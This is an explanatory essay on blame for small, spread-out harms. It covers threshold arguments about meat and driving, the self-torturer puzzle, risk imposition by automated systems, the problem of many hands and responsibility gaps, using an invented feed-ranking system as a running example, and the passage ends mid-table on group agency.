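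Budolfson accepts for the sake of argument that all these cases have thresholds, but he objects to inferring the expected effect of one act from the average effect of many.

He imagines a man called Richard who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. Every month Richard prints 20,000, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour who burns them in his stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month. Crossing that threshold would therefore produce 5,000 extra shirts. One purchase would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of crossing the threshold to cause one extra shirt in expectation.

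The real chance is much smaller. Suppose Richard's monthly sales follow a bell curve with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500. The chance that one purchase takes him from 18,000 to 18,001 is then about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that chance by 5,000 shirts gives an expected effect of about 0.00000006 shirts. The threshold is large, but a customer who knows Richard's sales history knows that sales are nowhere near it.

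Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers. Supermarkets and wholesalers always have some meat that goes out of date, which they may sell for dog food, so one more sale may just mean slightly less dog food. The buffers don't have to be large as long as they are reliable. He compares this with an election: when one candidate has a safe lead, the chance of one vote deciding the result quickly becomes almost zero.

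He adds that farmers may not respond much even if a purchase affects the price they receive. American ranchers who own their land tend to raise as many cattle as the land and their budgets can support. If conditions worsen, they may feed the herd less before changing its size. Ranchers who lease grazing land from the government usually keep the maximum number their permits allow. A price change of one cent would therefore have far less effect on the number of cattle than Kagan's argument requires.

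Budolfson also describes a household that turns off its lights. The voltage in the neighbourhood changes slightly, but the power company can't measure the difference and will almost certainly generate the same amount of electricity.

However, a buffer doesn't always break the connection between sales and production. Kagan's butcher might start the day with 30 chickens and order 25 more when only five are left. He keeps those five as a buffer, so every 25 sales still lead to an order. Richard's surplus, by contrast, goes into a stove at the end of the month, so an extra sale just leaves less to burn. The effect of a purchase depends on whether somebody eventually replaces what the customer took. A buffer may only delay the effect if businesses adjust their spare stock to match sales, but it can absorb the effect entirely if they throw away the surplus and produce the same amount again.

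This makes the dispute largely empirical. Kagan's assumption that butchers don't let unsold chickens pile up is plausible for a shop, but we can infer little from it about a ranch several steps away. Norcross replies that objections like Budolfson's don't undermine his and Kagan's calculations, and that even significantly different figures could justify the same behaviour. Brian Hedden, whose reply Asker summarises, thinks people rarely know where the thresholds are or how near they are to one. He concedes that the expected effect will most likely shrink as people learn more, but to dismiss it altogether they would need details they don't have in practice.

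Budolfson has shown that nobody can calculate the effect of one act simply by dividing the total harm by the number of acts, but not that this average is always too high. A customer who knew that sales were just below the threshold for a new order would have a much greater chance than average of triggering one.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky rejects Kagan and Budolfson's shared assumption that an act can be useful only if it might make a difference. In the blog post *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she discusses a woman who votes for Hillary Clinton. The woman may think of her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory while admitting that it will almost certainly not decide the election, and Nefsky thinks the woman is getting something right.

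On Nefsky's account, as Asker sets it out, an act can help bring about an outcome if two conditions hold. The outcome might fail to happen partly because too few people act in that way, and it might happen partly because enough of them do. Pouring a pint into the cart meets both conditions as long as it is uncertain whether the men will get enough water. It can help even if no single pint makes a difference to how anyone feels.

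An act can also be part of the cause of an outcome without helping. Suppose the passengers on a sinking ship bail out water with buckets, but the ship has infallible pumps that will start just before it is too late. If the passengers clear the water in time, each bucketful is part of what saved the ship, but it was superfluous because the pumps would have saved the ship anyway. Nefsky's later paper adds a similar backup to the water case, a perfectly reliable machine set up by Bill Gates that will fill the cart whatever anyone gives. She thinks people have a much stronger reason to give their pint when the outcome is still open, and that accounts based only on membership of a group can't explain this difference.

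Katz puts more weight on being part of the cause. He argues that a purchase helps cause a harm even when the harm would have happened anyway because so many other people buy the product, and that the buyer can become complicit through that purchase. On Nefsky's account, such a purchase could be as superfluous as a bucketful of water on a ship with infallible pumps.

Nefsky's account avoids the argument about whether every case has a threshold, but she still has to explain how strong the reason to help is. She suggests that this depends on how bad the outcome is, how uncertain it still is, and how much the act could contribute to it. Asker uses these factors against her. Governments could reduce the suffering of farm animals by banning certain practices, and investors could pay for the development of other foods. A boycott might come too late or involve too few people, and producers might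 find new markets or cheaper methods. The reason to avoid one purchase then rests on a small chance of contributing a small amount to an uncertain improvement. Asker thinks other considerations could easily outweigh such a reason, just as they could outweigh a very small expected harm.

Nefsky could answer that any progress towards a good outcome is a strong reason to act, even if the contribution is tiny. Asker replies that a defender of expected harm could just as easily say that any chance of making a difference is a strong reason, however small the chance. Neither claim is convincing without an explanation of why the size of the contribution or the chance shouldn't matter.

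*What is the point of helping?* makes the more basic objection that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, which might mean that people never have the kind of reason to help that she describes. The paper also argues that even if people sometimes have a reason to act when they seem unable to make a difference, Nefsky has not identified that reason.

### Driving and climate change

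Emissions are probably the most important real example. In *It's Not My Fault*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that climate change is so large in scale that his own driving makes no difference. John Broome, in work from 2019 that Asker cites, assesses emissions by their expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible results, each weighted by its probability. On this kind of account, a drive that will probably harm nobody can still be wrong because it might do serious harm.

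An invented example shows how the two positions differ. If ten billion similar drives together caused 1,000 deaths, the average would be one ten-millionth of a death per drive. That average would be the same even if Sinnott-Armstrong is right that almost none of these drives makes any difference. To show that his own drive had no significant expected harm, he would need a reason to think its effect was well below average.

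Budolfson's argument about buffers is weaker for emissions than for meat, because a car's exhaust enters the air whether or not an oil company notices the sale of the fuel. Someone who buys a seat on a plane that will fly anyway is more like the customer in the chicken shop, because the extra emissions depend mostly on whether the airline eventually schedules more flights. If climate damage comes in sudden steps, a driver is also unlikely to know how close the next step is, and nobody can make the equivalent of the phone call from the Friends of Chicken Consumption.

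The expected harm may still be small enough for a good reason to outweigh it. If each death takes away forty years of life, one ten-millionth of a death amounts to about two minutes. Driving an injured person to hospital is obviously worth that. A drive purely for fun is less obviously worth it, though someone who enjoys it for a whole afternoon might think so. Broome's approach replaces Sinnott-Armstrong's question of whether the drive does anything with whether its benefits are worth the risk. The answer depends on the real figures, which can't be found by philosophical argument.

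Nefsky's account gives the driver a different reason to drive less. Future emissions still affect how severe the climate damage will be, so driving less could be part of what limits it. The driver would not have this reason if the climate had already passed a point after which nothing could reduce the damage. Asker thinks this reason is weak too, because regulation and new technology are likely to have much more effect than individual choices about driving.

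### What this means for the ranking system

The ranking system causes an expected 365 illnesses a year, or one per ten million inferences. The harm could come about in several ways that all give this average.

The simplest possibility is that each inference independently has a one in ten million chance of making its user ill. About 365 inferences a year are then pivotal, and somebody with perfect knowledge could identify each one.

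Alternatively, users might fall ill only after seeing a certain number of posts. Suppose each user has a personal limit, spread evenly across users between one and ten million inferences. The company runs the system for one year and then shuts it down, so each user goes through 3,650 inferences. About 365 of the million users reach their limit and fall ill. But one inference fewer would have saved a user only if their limit was exactly 3,650, and the expected number of such users is 0.1. In about nine years out of ten there would be no such user, and none of the 3.65 billion inferences would be pivotal. In the remaining years, all 3,650 inferences for at least one user would be pivotal. Averaged over many possible years, this again gives 365 pivotal inferences a year, or one in ten million.

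The harm might also be graded, with every inference making its user very slightly less healthy. If each inference does a ten-millionth as much harm as one illness, the total harm is again equivalent to 365 illnesses.

| How the harm comes about | Expected harm per inference | Inferences that are pivotal for an illness |
|---|---|---|
| Rare independent triggers | One ten-millionth of an illness | About 365 a year |
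| Personal limits | One ten-millionth of an illness | None in most years, thousands in a few |
| Equal slices of harm | One ten-millionth of an illness | None, though each does a little damage |

The company has the same evidence in all three versions, so someone who judges acts by their expected harm should treat them alike. Those who think an act can be wrong only if it made a difference have to distinguish between them. In the version with personal limits, they would usually have to say that no inference was wrong, even though 365 people fell ill. This is a reason to doubt that pivotality alone can decide whether an act is wrong.

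Budolfson's objection still applies to anyone who knows only the total number of illnesses. Suppose 365 vulnerable users fall ill if they go through more than 3,000 inferences in a year, and everyone else is safe. Cutting each user's daily inferences from ten to nine would leave 3,285 a year and prevent no illnesses. Cutting them to eight would leave 2,920 and prevent all 365. Someone using the average would have predicted about 37 fewer illnesses after the first cut and 73 fewer after both. A real company would therefore have to test how the number of illnesses changes with use.

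In all these versions, the company can't use the excuse the way a driver or shopper can, because the company controls every inference. The excuse could at most cover someone who decides about a single inference, and nobody at the company does that.

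## Arguments about whether there was a decisive decision after all

Nobody at the ranking company makes decisions about individual inferences, but somebody may have made a larger decision that settled all of them. Some philosophers argue that every step in a harmful series can be reasonable, in which case there may be no decision to condemn. Others reply that at least one step must be a mistake, or that the steps are the wrong thing to judge because they all follow from one earlier act.

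### The heap and the self-torturer

The oldest argument about small steps is the heap paradox, or sorites, from the Greek word for heap. It is usually credited to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*. The earlier puzzle about adding grains of sand is a version of it. If one more grain never turns a collection into a heap, even a million grains can't be a heap. Anyone who denies that one grain never makes the difference seems to need an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, and nobody can say what that number is.

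Someone could use the same reasoning to clear the ranking system of blame. One inference does no serious harm to the public. If one more inference can never turn a system that has done no serious harm into one that has, then 3.65 billion inferences do no serious harm either. That conclusion is plainly false, since 365 people are ill, but it is hard to identify the inference at which the harm became serious.

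The heap paradox is about when a word applies, but the American philosopher Warren Quinn gave a similar argument about what to do. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), he imagined a man who agrees to wear a device like the harmless torturers' machine but controls it himself. Its dial has settings numbered from 0 to 1,000, and neighbouring settings again feel the same. Each week he may try all the settings. He must then either leave the dial where it was or move it up by one and receive $10,000. Under the terms in the 1994 reprint, he may never turn it back.

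Every week the man has what Quinn calls a "clear and repeatable reason" to raise the setting, because he gets $10,000 for a change he can't feel. After 1,000 weeks, or about nineteen years, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to setting 0. He prefers each setting to the one before it, but he also prefers the first to the last. Philosophers call such preferences intransitive, and they violate standard theories of rational choice.

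Quinn thought the man was wrong to consider each week separately and should instead look at the whole series, choose a reasonable place to stop and keep to it. In the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), the philosopher Luke Elson says he would accept £50,000 for an occasional ache in his arm, and admits that £40,000 or £60,000 would be just as reasonable. He says people often pick targets such as eight hours of sleep or 2°C of global warming in this way.

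Chrisoula Andreou argues in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005) that environmental damage doesn't require a conflict between people in which each polluter gains and everyone shares the harm. A single person, or a completely united group, can ruin an environment through steps with negligible effects, each of which follows from well-informed and understandable preferences. If she is right, the ranking company's control over every inference would not be enough to protect its users, because the company could still go much too far if it considered each small addition separately.

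### Whether some step must be a mistake

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's reasoning is mistaken, and they apply their answer to tiny harms spread over many people. Huemer (2018), in *The Self-Torturer*, argues that pain can get worse even when the person can't detect the change, and that this undetectable harm can outweigh an obvious benefit like $10,000. At some setting, then, going up is worse than stopping, even though the two feel the same.

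Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, sets out the reasoning behind this reply. The first payments are worth the pain to the man but the last ones are not, so somewhere in between they must stop being worth it. Economists reason the same way about pollution taxes, which aim to stop pollution at the level where one more unit would do society more harm than good.

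Suppose, using invented numbers, that each notch lowers the man's wellbeing by one unit and each payment raises it by 100 units divided by the number of the payment, so the first adds 100 units and the second adds 50. The hundredth payment adds one unit, which exactly offsets the pain of that notch. The next adds only 0.99 units, so every step from then on makes him worse off. At setting 100 he has a million dollars and is about 419 units better off than at the start, but at setting 1,000 he is about 251 units worse off than at the start.

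The first mistake in this example is step 101, but it makes him only a hundredth of a unit worse off. Going from 100 to 1,000 makes him about 670 units worse off, and nearly all of that loss comes from the other 899 steps. So even if a critic is right that some step was worse than stopping, it doesn't follow that any step was decisive.

Budolfson also describes a case that makes the critics' answer harder to accept. In it, the man knows he is at the best possible setting and has just one chance to go up. Taking the extra $10,000 may still seem sensible, because the added pain is too small to matter to him. Someone might defend this choice on the principle that it is rational to accept a significant gain if it involves no significant loss. Many people would reject that principle, since it would also justify every step on the way to agony.

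In her book *Choosing Well*, which Budolfson discusses, Andreou argues that the man can sort the outcomes into broad categories, such as terrible and great, and that he must not end up with a terrible one when great ones were available. Her argument does not require an exact best setting, because he may stop at any of the great ones, even though he would have preferred to take one more step.

Part of the disagreement is whether the self-torturer puzzle is just the heap paradox in another form. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman say it is not, and use the puzzle to argue that the standard theory of rational choice needs radical changes. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, thinks their argument fails. If he is right, the puzzle may show only that words like "agony" are vague, which would be a poor reason to change the theory.

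The ranking system is simpler than the dial in that, if every inference carries the same risk, the three-billionth is no worse than the first. Each exchanges a second of extra attention for a one in ten million chance of illness. If that exchange is unacceptable, it was unacceptable from the beginning, so it makes no sense to ask when the company should have stopped. The self-torturer also gets the money himself, whereas here the company gains the attention and the users become ill, so a step that looks reasonable to the company may not look reasonable to the users.

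### Judging the rule instead of the inference

All 3.65 billion inferences follow one decision rule. On the opposing view, the act to judge is choosing, releasing or continuing to use that rule, so there was a moment of choice, although it may have come long before anyone fell ill.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma shows that the level at which people frame a decision can change which option seems right. She treats automated systems as moral proxies, which make decisions on behalf of people. Her moral proxy problem is that it is often unclear which people they act for. A self-driving car might act for a low-level agent, such as the owner who would otherwise have been driving, or for high-level agents, such as designers and regulators, who can control the behaviour of many cars at once.

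Thoma's main example is an automated rescue centre that can send a team to only one of two accidents. At Accident 1 the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2 it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Going to Accident 2 saves more people on average (1.5), but Thoma thinks many people would choose Accident 1 to be sure of saving someone. This is risk aversion, the willingness to accept a lower average to avoid the worst results. She sees nothing irrational or immoral about it in this case.

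Suppose a designer has to settle a hundred such choices in advance, all in the same way, and the outcomes are independent. Always choosing Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 below 0.5 per cent (it is about 0.04 per cent). Choosing Accident 1 seemed cautious in a single case, but across all hundred it is almost certain to save fewer people and would be unreasonable.

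The closer the options are in the average number of lives saved, the more repetitions this takes. Thoma also considers a version in which the team has only a 34 per cent chance of saving the three people at Accident 2, an average of 1.02 lives. After a hundred repetitions, the designer who always chose Accident 2 would still have about a 46 per cent chance of saving fewer people than the designer who always chose Accident 1. It would take more than 30,000 repetitions to bring that chance below 0.5 per cent.

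A similar change occurs in the ranking example as the scale increases. The figures below assume that cases of illness are independent.

| What someone approves | Expected illnesses | Chance of at least one illness |
|---|---|---|
| One inference | 0.0000001 | 1 in 10 million |
| One user's inferences for a year | 0.000365 | About 1 in 2,740 |
| Everyone's inferences for a day | 1 | 63 per cent |
| Everyone's inferences for a week | 7 | 99.9 per cent |
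| Everyone's inferences for a year | 365 | Practically 100 per cent |

A single inference almost certainly harms nobody, but whoever approves the rule for a year can expect about 365 victims, with a 95 per cent chance that the number will be between 328 and 402. That person cannot know who the victims will be, but can be as sure as Foot's tram driver that there will be some.

The expected harm per inference is the same in every row, so people who judge acts strictly by expected harm should reach the same verdict at every level. The level matters to people who disregard very small risks. If a company's policy were to ignore any risk below one in a million, it would approve every inference without ever considering the resulting 365 illnesses.

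Automation may even have created a new decision. In her LSE article, Thoma points out that laws can only partly control how drivers or doctors behave, so in many cases nobody faced a single choice covering all their actions, as a designer or regulator does now. Human editors who each chose a few posts might have done the same total harm without anyone being able to approve it as a whole.

Thoma does not think the higher level is always the right one. People reasonably disagree about how much risk to take, so a designer who imposes one attitude on everyone overrides many of them. The owner of a self-driving car may be inside it when it crashes, and will have to live with the memory. Judging from the higher level also gives companies and governments control over decisions that many separate people used to make. But judging from the lower level can lead to total outcomes that are almost certainly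 worse, and she thinks its supporters have not acknowledged this.

The case for the lower level is weak for the ranking system. It requires treating the system as a proxy for each reader, who might accept a one in ten million risk for a more interesting post. But the readers in the example don't know about the risk, and training selected the alarming posts because they served the company's objective.

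### Self-driving cars in ordinary traffic

Writers on self-driving cars have had a similar argument about which decisions to examine. Much early work asked whom a car should hit if it could not avoid hitting somebody. Johannes Himmelreich doubts that this situation will often arise. In Keeling's summary of his argument, a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can probably avoid the dilemma, and a car moving too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose. Himmelreich, like Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, is more concerned with ordinary driving, such as how hard a car should brake near a crossing when a pedestrian might step out. Nyholm and Smids add that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about outcomes that are certain.

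Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, that a self-driving car would probably never face a single, isolated decision with known results. Its sensors give it incomplete information, so it repeatedly estimates the state of the road, acts, observes the result and updates its estimate. Its actions also depend on its training, in which numerical rewards make some actions more likely than others, and engineers choose what earns a reward.

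Roff thinks it absurd to say that a self-driving car has a moral duty not to kill, but she sees nothing absurd in questioning the engineers who chose its objectives. They have to settle ordinary trade-offs, such as between saving energy and keeping passengers comfortable. She also considers effects beyond road safety. For example, shops might use self-driving cars to deliver goods to wealthy customers, while poor areas without a supermarket gain nothing.

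One of Thoma's examples shows how much an ordinary manoeuvre can matter when many cars make it. A car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person, while changing lanes carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Many drivers might stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. If 100,000 cars stayed in their lane, about 300 people would die, compared with about 200 if they all changed lanes.

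Keeling argues that artificial cases like the trolley problem can isolate what matters morally, though he doesn't treat them as instructions for cars. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which helps explain how real gases behave even though no real gas is ideal. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and a self-driving car could save the crowd by ramming and killing him. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake instead, even though more people will die. If so, the number of deaths can't be all that matters, and the difference between doing harm and allowing it may matter too.

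He answers Nyholm and Smids in a similar way. Engineers can't work out the expected value of an action until someone has decided what makes an outcome good or bad, and trolley cases can help with that decision. He concedes that the critics are right about the use of trolley cases as inputs to crash procedures. Some philosophers have designed procedures of this kind, which assume that the car has information it would not have, such as each person's chance of survival.

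Keeling's defence is compatible with judging the rule. Someone choosing a rule for a feed would still have to decide how many hours of attention, if any, could justify one illness. An artificial case might help them decide, but it would not help anyone find out who made the choice, or whether anyone did.

### Rules that change every week

Judging the rule is harder if no rule lasts for long. Suppose twenty teams each change one part of the ranking system every week, or 1,040 changes a year. By the end of the year, the system is making people ill at a rate of 365 a year. If the changes contributed equally, each added about 0.35 cases a year. Each team could measure its gain in attention, but no practical trial would detect an increase that small against a background of 10,000 cases. The teams are in much the same position as the self-torturer, except that they can usually undo their changes.

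One could judge each week's version of the system separately. If the harm were spread evenly over the year, each version would cause about seven illnesses, and the chance that it caused none would be less than one in a thousand. The company would then have made 52 decisions, each almost certain to harm somebody and each accounting for about 2 per cent of the total harm.

It seems better to judge the procedure for approving changes. If a change goes live whenever it increases attention, with no other check required, that procedure is itself a decision rule, applied to changes instead of posts. Whoever adopted it could have required a check on health. That check would have to measure the combined effect of many changes, for instance by keeping some users on last year's version, because testing each change separately would find nothing.

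This answer works only if somebody did adopt the procedure. In some companies it may have developed from the habits of separate teams, and each new habit may have seemed harmless. A senior manager may still have had the power to stop it, but then the manager could be criticised for failing to make a decision rather than for making a bad one.

### Effects that nobody knew at release

The figure of 328 to 402 victims holds only if the person approving the rule knows the risk per inference. Suppose instead that, given what anyone knows before release, there is a one in ten chance that the rule will cause 3,650 illnesses a year and a nine in ten chance that it will cause none. The expected number is still 365 a year, but the person who approves the rule will probably harm nobody. Running the system more often does not reduce this uncertainty, because every inference depends on the same unknown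 fact. Thoma's argument from repetition relies on independent cases, so it does not apply within a single release.

The argument could apply to a series of releases. A company that released a hundred such rules, each with an independent one-in-ten risk of harm, would expect about ten to be harmful and could be almost certain that at least one was. Its testing policy would then be open to the same criticism as the original ranking rule. A small company that releases one product has no such series, but a regulator who supervises a hundred small companies oversees one.

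Testing before release might not settle the matter. At the original risk, if the company gave the feed to half of its million users for a year and withheld it from the rest, it should expect about 5,182 cases among those with the feed and 5,000 among those without it. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 100. By the usual statistical standard, a difference counts only if chance would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. The trial would fail to meet that standard, and so miss the harm, slightly more often than not. A one-week trial would be almost useless, because the expected difference would be three or four cases, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 14.

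Learning systems complicate the question further because their behaviour may change with the situation. Roff warns that a completely new situation could make a self-driving car act in ways nobody could have foreseen. She infers that the people behind such a system are at best distantly responsible for what it does, which is hard to reconcile with her call to question the engineers. Perhaps the engineers can answer for the objective and the amount of testing, but not for every result.

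If the company could not have known about the harm at release, the relevant decision is its later one to keep the rule. That decision may not have a clear date either. Evidence of harm usually builds up gradually, and one more patient rarely turns weak evidence into strong evidence. Budolfson makes a similar point about the self-torturer, who does not know at the start what it is like to live with the pain and the money, and so can't identify the best setting. By the time he is confident which setting was best, he may have passed it.

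A company could deal with this by deciding in advance when it will review the evidence and what result would make it withdraw the rule. The exact threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, like Elson's £50,000, but it would give the company a definite point at which to decide. The company would also need to know when it may change its mind. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers when it is rational to revise earlier intentions in such cases. Good evidence that the illness was milder than expected would be a reason to raise the threshold, but the tiny size of the next week's harm would not, since every week's harm will be tiny.

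### Harm that needs several companies

The hardest case for the opposing view is one in which no company's rule is harmful on its own. Suppose several companies run feeds that the same people use, and each company makes ten inferences a day for each person. People fall ill only if their total exceeds 25 inferences a day.

With three companies, each person gets 30 a day, and any one company could prevent every illness by withdrawing. With four, each person gets 40. If one company withdraws, each person still gets 30 and no illness is prevented, so no company's decision is pivotal. The companies are in the same position as Kagan's customers on a day when one fewer purchase would not have changed the butcher's order. Moving from inferences to rules only shifts the problem from one company's many outputs to the decisions of several companies.

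Someone could move up another level and judge a joint decision. Thoma discusses such a case from the work of Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller. If car owners could choose ethical settings for their own cars, each might choose a selfish one, even though all of them would prefer everyone to choose an altruistic one. They would then all have reason to accept a compulsory altruistic setting. The four companies may have no such reason, because their users are the ones who fall ill and every company would lose attention under a joint limit.

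A regulator with power over all four could set a limit of 25 inferences a day, and choosing whether to do so would come close to a decisive decision. But regulators can themselves be small parts of a larger problem. In his University of Reading article, Elson observes that governments face the same temptation to turn the dial when they choose policies. If one medium-sized country slightly reduces its flights, the people who lose their jobs will notice, but the effect on the climate will be negligible. He concludes that governments should keep to an agreed target even when each sacrifice seems pointless by itself.

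That advice assumes an agreed target. If the four feeds operated in different countries and no authority covered them all, people could blame governments for failing to create such an authority. They would find it much harder to identify a decision that caused the illnesses.

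## Arguments about who is responsible when many people contributed

Even if the real decision was which ranking rule to use, a company rarely leaves that decision to one person. Suppose four people were involved in the invented system.

- The product manager chose minutes spent on the feed as the objective. An analyst has since told her that heavy users seem to fall ill slightly more often, but she has no authority to withdraw the system.
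- The engineer trained the model on that objective. He could retrain it, but he has never seen any health data.
- The executive can shut the system down whenever she likes. She has never asked whether it affects anyone's health.
- The user reads the feed for half an hour a day and knows nothing about the risk. He often clicks on alarming posts, and the company trains the model on those clicks.

None of the four clearly meets both the knowledge and control conditions for blame, yet the three employees together had enough information and power to prevent the illnesses.

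### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson is usually credited with naming this difficulty. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) discusses government decisions, to which many officials contribute. Thompson rejected two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the whole group. He preferred to ask whether each official's conduct helped cause the result and whether that official acted knowingly and freely.

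In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, listing many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three were that developers could dismiss faults as "bugs", people could blame the computer, and firms could own software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, returns to these barriers. Machine learning makes it easier to dismiss faults as bugs, because every statistical model makes some errors. Blaming the computer has become harder, at least in California. According to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, since January 2026 defendants in civil cases there may not argue that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they may still dispute causation and foreseeability.

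When many people contribute to a harm, this can prevent anyone from being blamed in three ways, which need different remedies. Control may be divided, so that nobody can change the outcome alone, or people may disagree about who had control. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, in which the families of dead patients allege that an algorithm denied care that physicians had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says it used the tool only as a clinical guide, never to decide coverage. If the families are right, the important choice was to rely on the algorithm, but on the company's account one would have to look at whoever made each coverage decision.

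The people involved may also know different things. The analyst's finding reached the product manager but not the executive, who could have acted on it. Software can make the relevant facts harder to collect. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, the Harvard law lecturer Jordi Weinstock describes a person who gives an AI agent a task, which the agent divides among thousands of other agents. No human can easily reconstruct the decisions afterwards.

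The last cause is staff turnover. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that an organisation's structure often results from many decisions made over a long period, and that some of the people who made them will have left. If the engineer resigns, his successor inherits a model whose objective she didn't choose and may never have questioned.

Giving the product manager authority to pause the feed would solve her problem, but only if the analyst had written to her. Requiring all health findings to go to the executive would deal with divided knowledge. Even with both changes, the new engineer wouldn't know why her predecessor used minutes spent as a measure, so the company would also need to keep a record of its reasons and tests.

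Thompson thinks people in organisations escape blame too easily. The engineer might say that if he had refused to train the model, somebody else would have done it. But his replacement could say the same, and so could everyone after that, so nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the result would have depended on it had no other act been enough to produce that result.

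The executive might plead ignorance. Thompson rejects this plea when the ignorance is deliberate or negligent. He holds her responsible if she should have known that a certain kind of mistake was likely, even if she didn't foresee the particular one. An executive who rewards teams for increasing attention can expect them to neglect whatever might reduce it.

People who say they had no choice usually had choices they disliked. The product manager could not withdraw the feed, but she could have forwarded the analysis. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. It may be quite easy to identify who failed to forward a warning, even if it is impossible to say who caused 365 illnesses.

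Thompson acknowledges that even after everyone has received the blame they deserve under this approach, the harm may still seem far larger than the sum of their faults. For example, a disaster that causes 365 serious illnesses a year may involve lapses as minor as failing to forward an email.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of identifying who is responsible when many people contributed to a harm. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that for some machines there may be nobody responsible, even if only one person built the machine and only one person runs it.

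Matthias argues that the instruction manual for an ordinary product transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing how the product will behave. If someone burns down a house while using a candle properly, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that learns while in use fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. The delay was not necessarily a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

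His argument can be set out in six steps.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over its behaviour.
2. Machines that learn in use behave in ways that their makers and operators cannot predict in particular cases, and often cannot supervise.
3. People who can neither predict nor supervise a machine's behaviour do not have enough control over it.
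4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines do.
5. Society will keep using them, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.
6. So the gap will remain, and it will grow as the machines spread.

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman divides writers on responsibility gaps into those who deny that the gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who consider them a serious problem.

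Johannes Himmelreich rejects step 3. Writing about autonomous weapons, he argues that a commander can control whether a weapon does harm without controlling each thing it does. By the same reasoning, the executive controls whether the feed makes people ill, because she can switch it off, even though she doesn't know which post it will show next.

Daniel Tigard rejects step 1, at least as a requirement for every kind of responsibility. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he argues against the common assumption that technology creates such a gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice with several forms, one of which is answerability, or having to explain one's reasons. The engineer can explain why he trained the model on minutes spent even if he could not have predicted the illnesses. This may not satisfy the victims, who could reasonably want someone to blame.

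Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think step 4 treats several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps in responsibility: there may be nobody to blame, nobody able to explain a system's behaviour to the people it affects, no way for the public to hold officials to account, or nobody who recognises and carries out a duty to prevent harm. They also reject step 2's implication that machine learning is the main cause of all four. The executive's failure to ask about health is a gap of the fourth kind, and it would have been just as serious if human editors had chosen the posts.

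In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher accepts that gaps exist but argues that some should be welcomed. When every option involves a serious wrong or loss, leaving the choice to a machine may spare people a burden that nobody should have to carry. A hospital with one ventilator and two dying patients might face such a choice. The ranking company's choice was very different, since it could have shown the calm post and lost only a second of attention. A company might also create a gap on purpose if gaps protected it from blame.

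Step 3 is the weakest step when the harm is cumulative. Matthias considers the reply that a manufacturer can predict a machine's behaviour statistically, and dismisses it in a footnote. Knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't fail, so he thinks the figure doesn't help decide who is responsible. That may be true of one missed meeting, but the harm from the ranking system is the yearly total of illnesses. Somebody who knows the risk per inference can predict that total quite accurately, so the unpredictability of individual outputs doesn't excuse them.

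Matthias's argument is more convincing if nobody knows the risk. Even then, he concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers. The responsibility gap he describes is therefore narrower than it first appears, because it concerns what the machine did, and people can still be held responsible for releasing it.

### Blaming the organisation

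If individual faults don't fully account for the harm, perhaps the company deserves the rest of the blame. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this possibility in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that an organisation can be a group agent, one that forms its own aims and judgements and acts on them. Such an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, has the understanding and evidence to judge its options, and can control which one it takes.

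List and Pettit use a result about voting to answer the objection that a company's judgements are just its members' judgements added together. Suppose three directors at the ranking company each think that the rule should change only if the feed is making people ill, a calmer rule would prevent the illness, and the company can afford the change.

| | Is the feed making people ill? | Would a calmer rule prevent it? | Can the company afford it? | Change the rule? |
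|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

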